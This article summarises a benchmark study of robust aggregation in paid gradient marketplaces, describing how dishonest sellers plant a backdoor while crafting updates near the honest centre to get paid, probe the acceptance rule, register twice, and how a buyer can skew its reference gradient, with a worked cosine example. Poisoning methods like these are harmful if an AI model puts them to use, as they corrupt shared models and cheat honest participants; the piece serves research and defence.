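If a server pays only for the updates it accepts, its robust aggregation rule determines who earns money. In *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces*, Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz (2025) study a market in which a buyer, such as a hospital that wants a better diagnostic model, pays other institutions for gradients computed on their data. Nobody yet runs such a market at scale, but existing projects could be close to one. In the MELLODDY project, ten competing drug companies trained models on their private compound libraries under a cost-sharing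 agreement. To create a market, they would mainly have to replace that agreement with payment for each accepted update.

Song and colleagues tested plain averaging and 11 robust methods on five datasets of images, text and tables. By default, three of the ten sellers were dishonest and wanted to get paid while planting a backdoor in the model. The buyer had its own trusted data, equal to a generous 10 per cent of all the training data.

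The dishonest sellers estimated the centre of the honest updates and sent nearly identical updates close to it. Robust rules tended to accept these and reject honest updates from sellers with unusual data. The model could remain accurate while the money went to the dishonest sellers. Methods such as the trimmed mean don't avoid the problem, because they limit individual values without rejecting any seller, so the dishonest sellers are still paid along with everyone else.

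A seller that doesn't know the rule in advance can learn it by varying its updates slightly and seeing which ones earn a payment. In the benchmark, sellers that learned this way gave up revenue for tens of rounds and then had about 60 per cent of their updates accepted. They broke even after about 31 rounds, in a market that could run for 500. A server could slow this learning by reporting payments late or only in total, but honest sellers would also find it harder to learn why the server rejects their updates.

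Paying sellers in proportion to their weight in the aggregate, instead of all or nothing, did not solve the problem. The problem got worse over repeated tasks because underpaid honest sellers left while dishonest ones stayed. Honest sellers who added noise to protect privacy were also rejected more often. One operator can earn even more by registering as two clinics, since it gets paid twice and its two similar updates support each other.

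The buyer can cheat too, because some robust methods compare each update with a reference gradient that the buyer computes from its own data. Suppose the true reference is (1, 0.2), the buyer's favoured seller sends (1, 0), and a rival sends (0.9, 0.4). Both updates have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the reference, where 1 means exactly the same direction. If the buyer instead submits (1, −0.8) as its reference, the similarity falls to 0.78 for the favoured seller and 0.46 for the rival. A rule that accepts only updates above 0.7 now rejects the rival's update.

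A buyer might do this to direct payments to its own affiliate, reduce the total it owes or drive a competitor out of the market. Song and colleagues point out that running the rule on secure hardware wouldn't prevent this. The hardware can prove that the server applied the rule correctly, but not that the buyer's reference or the sellers' updates were honest.
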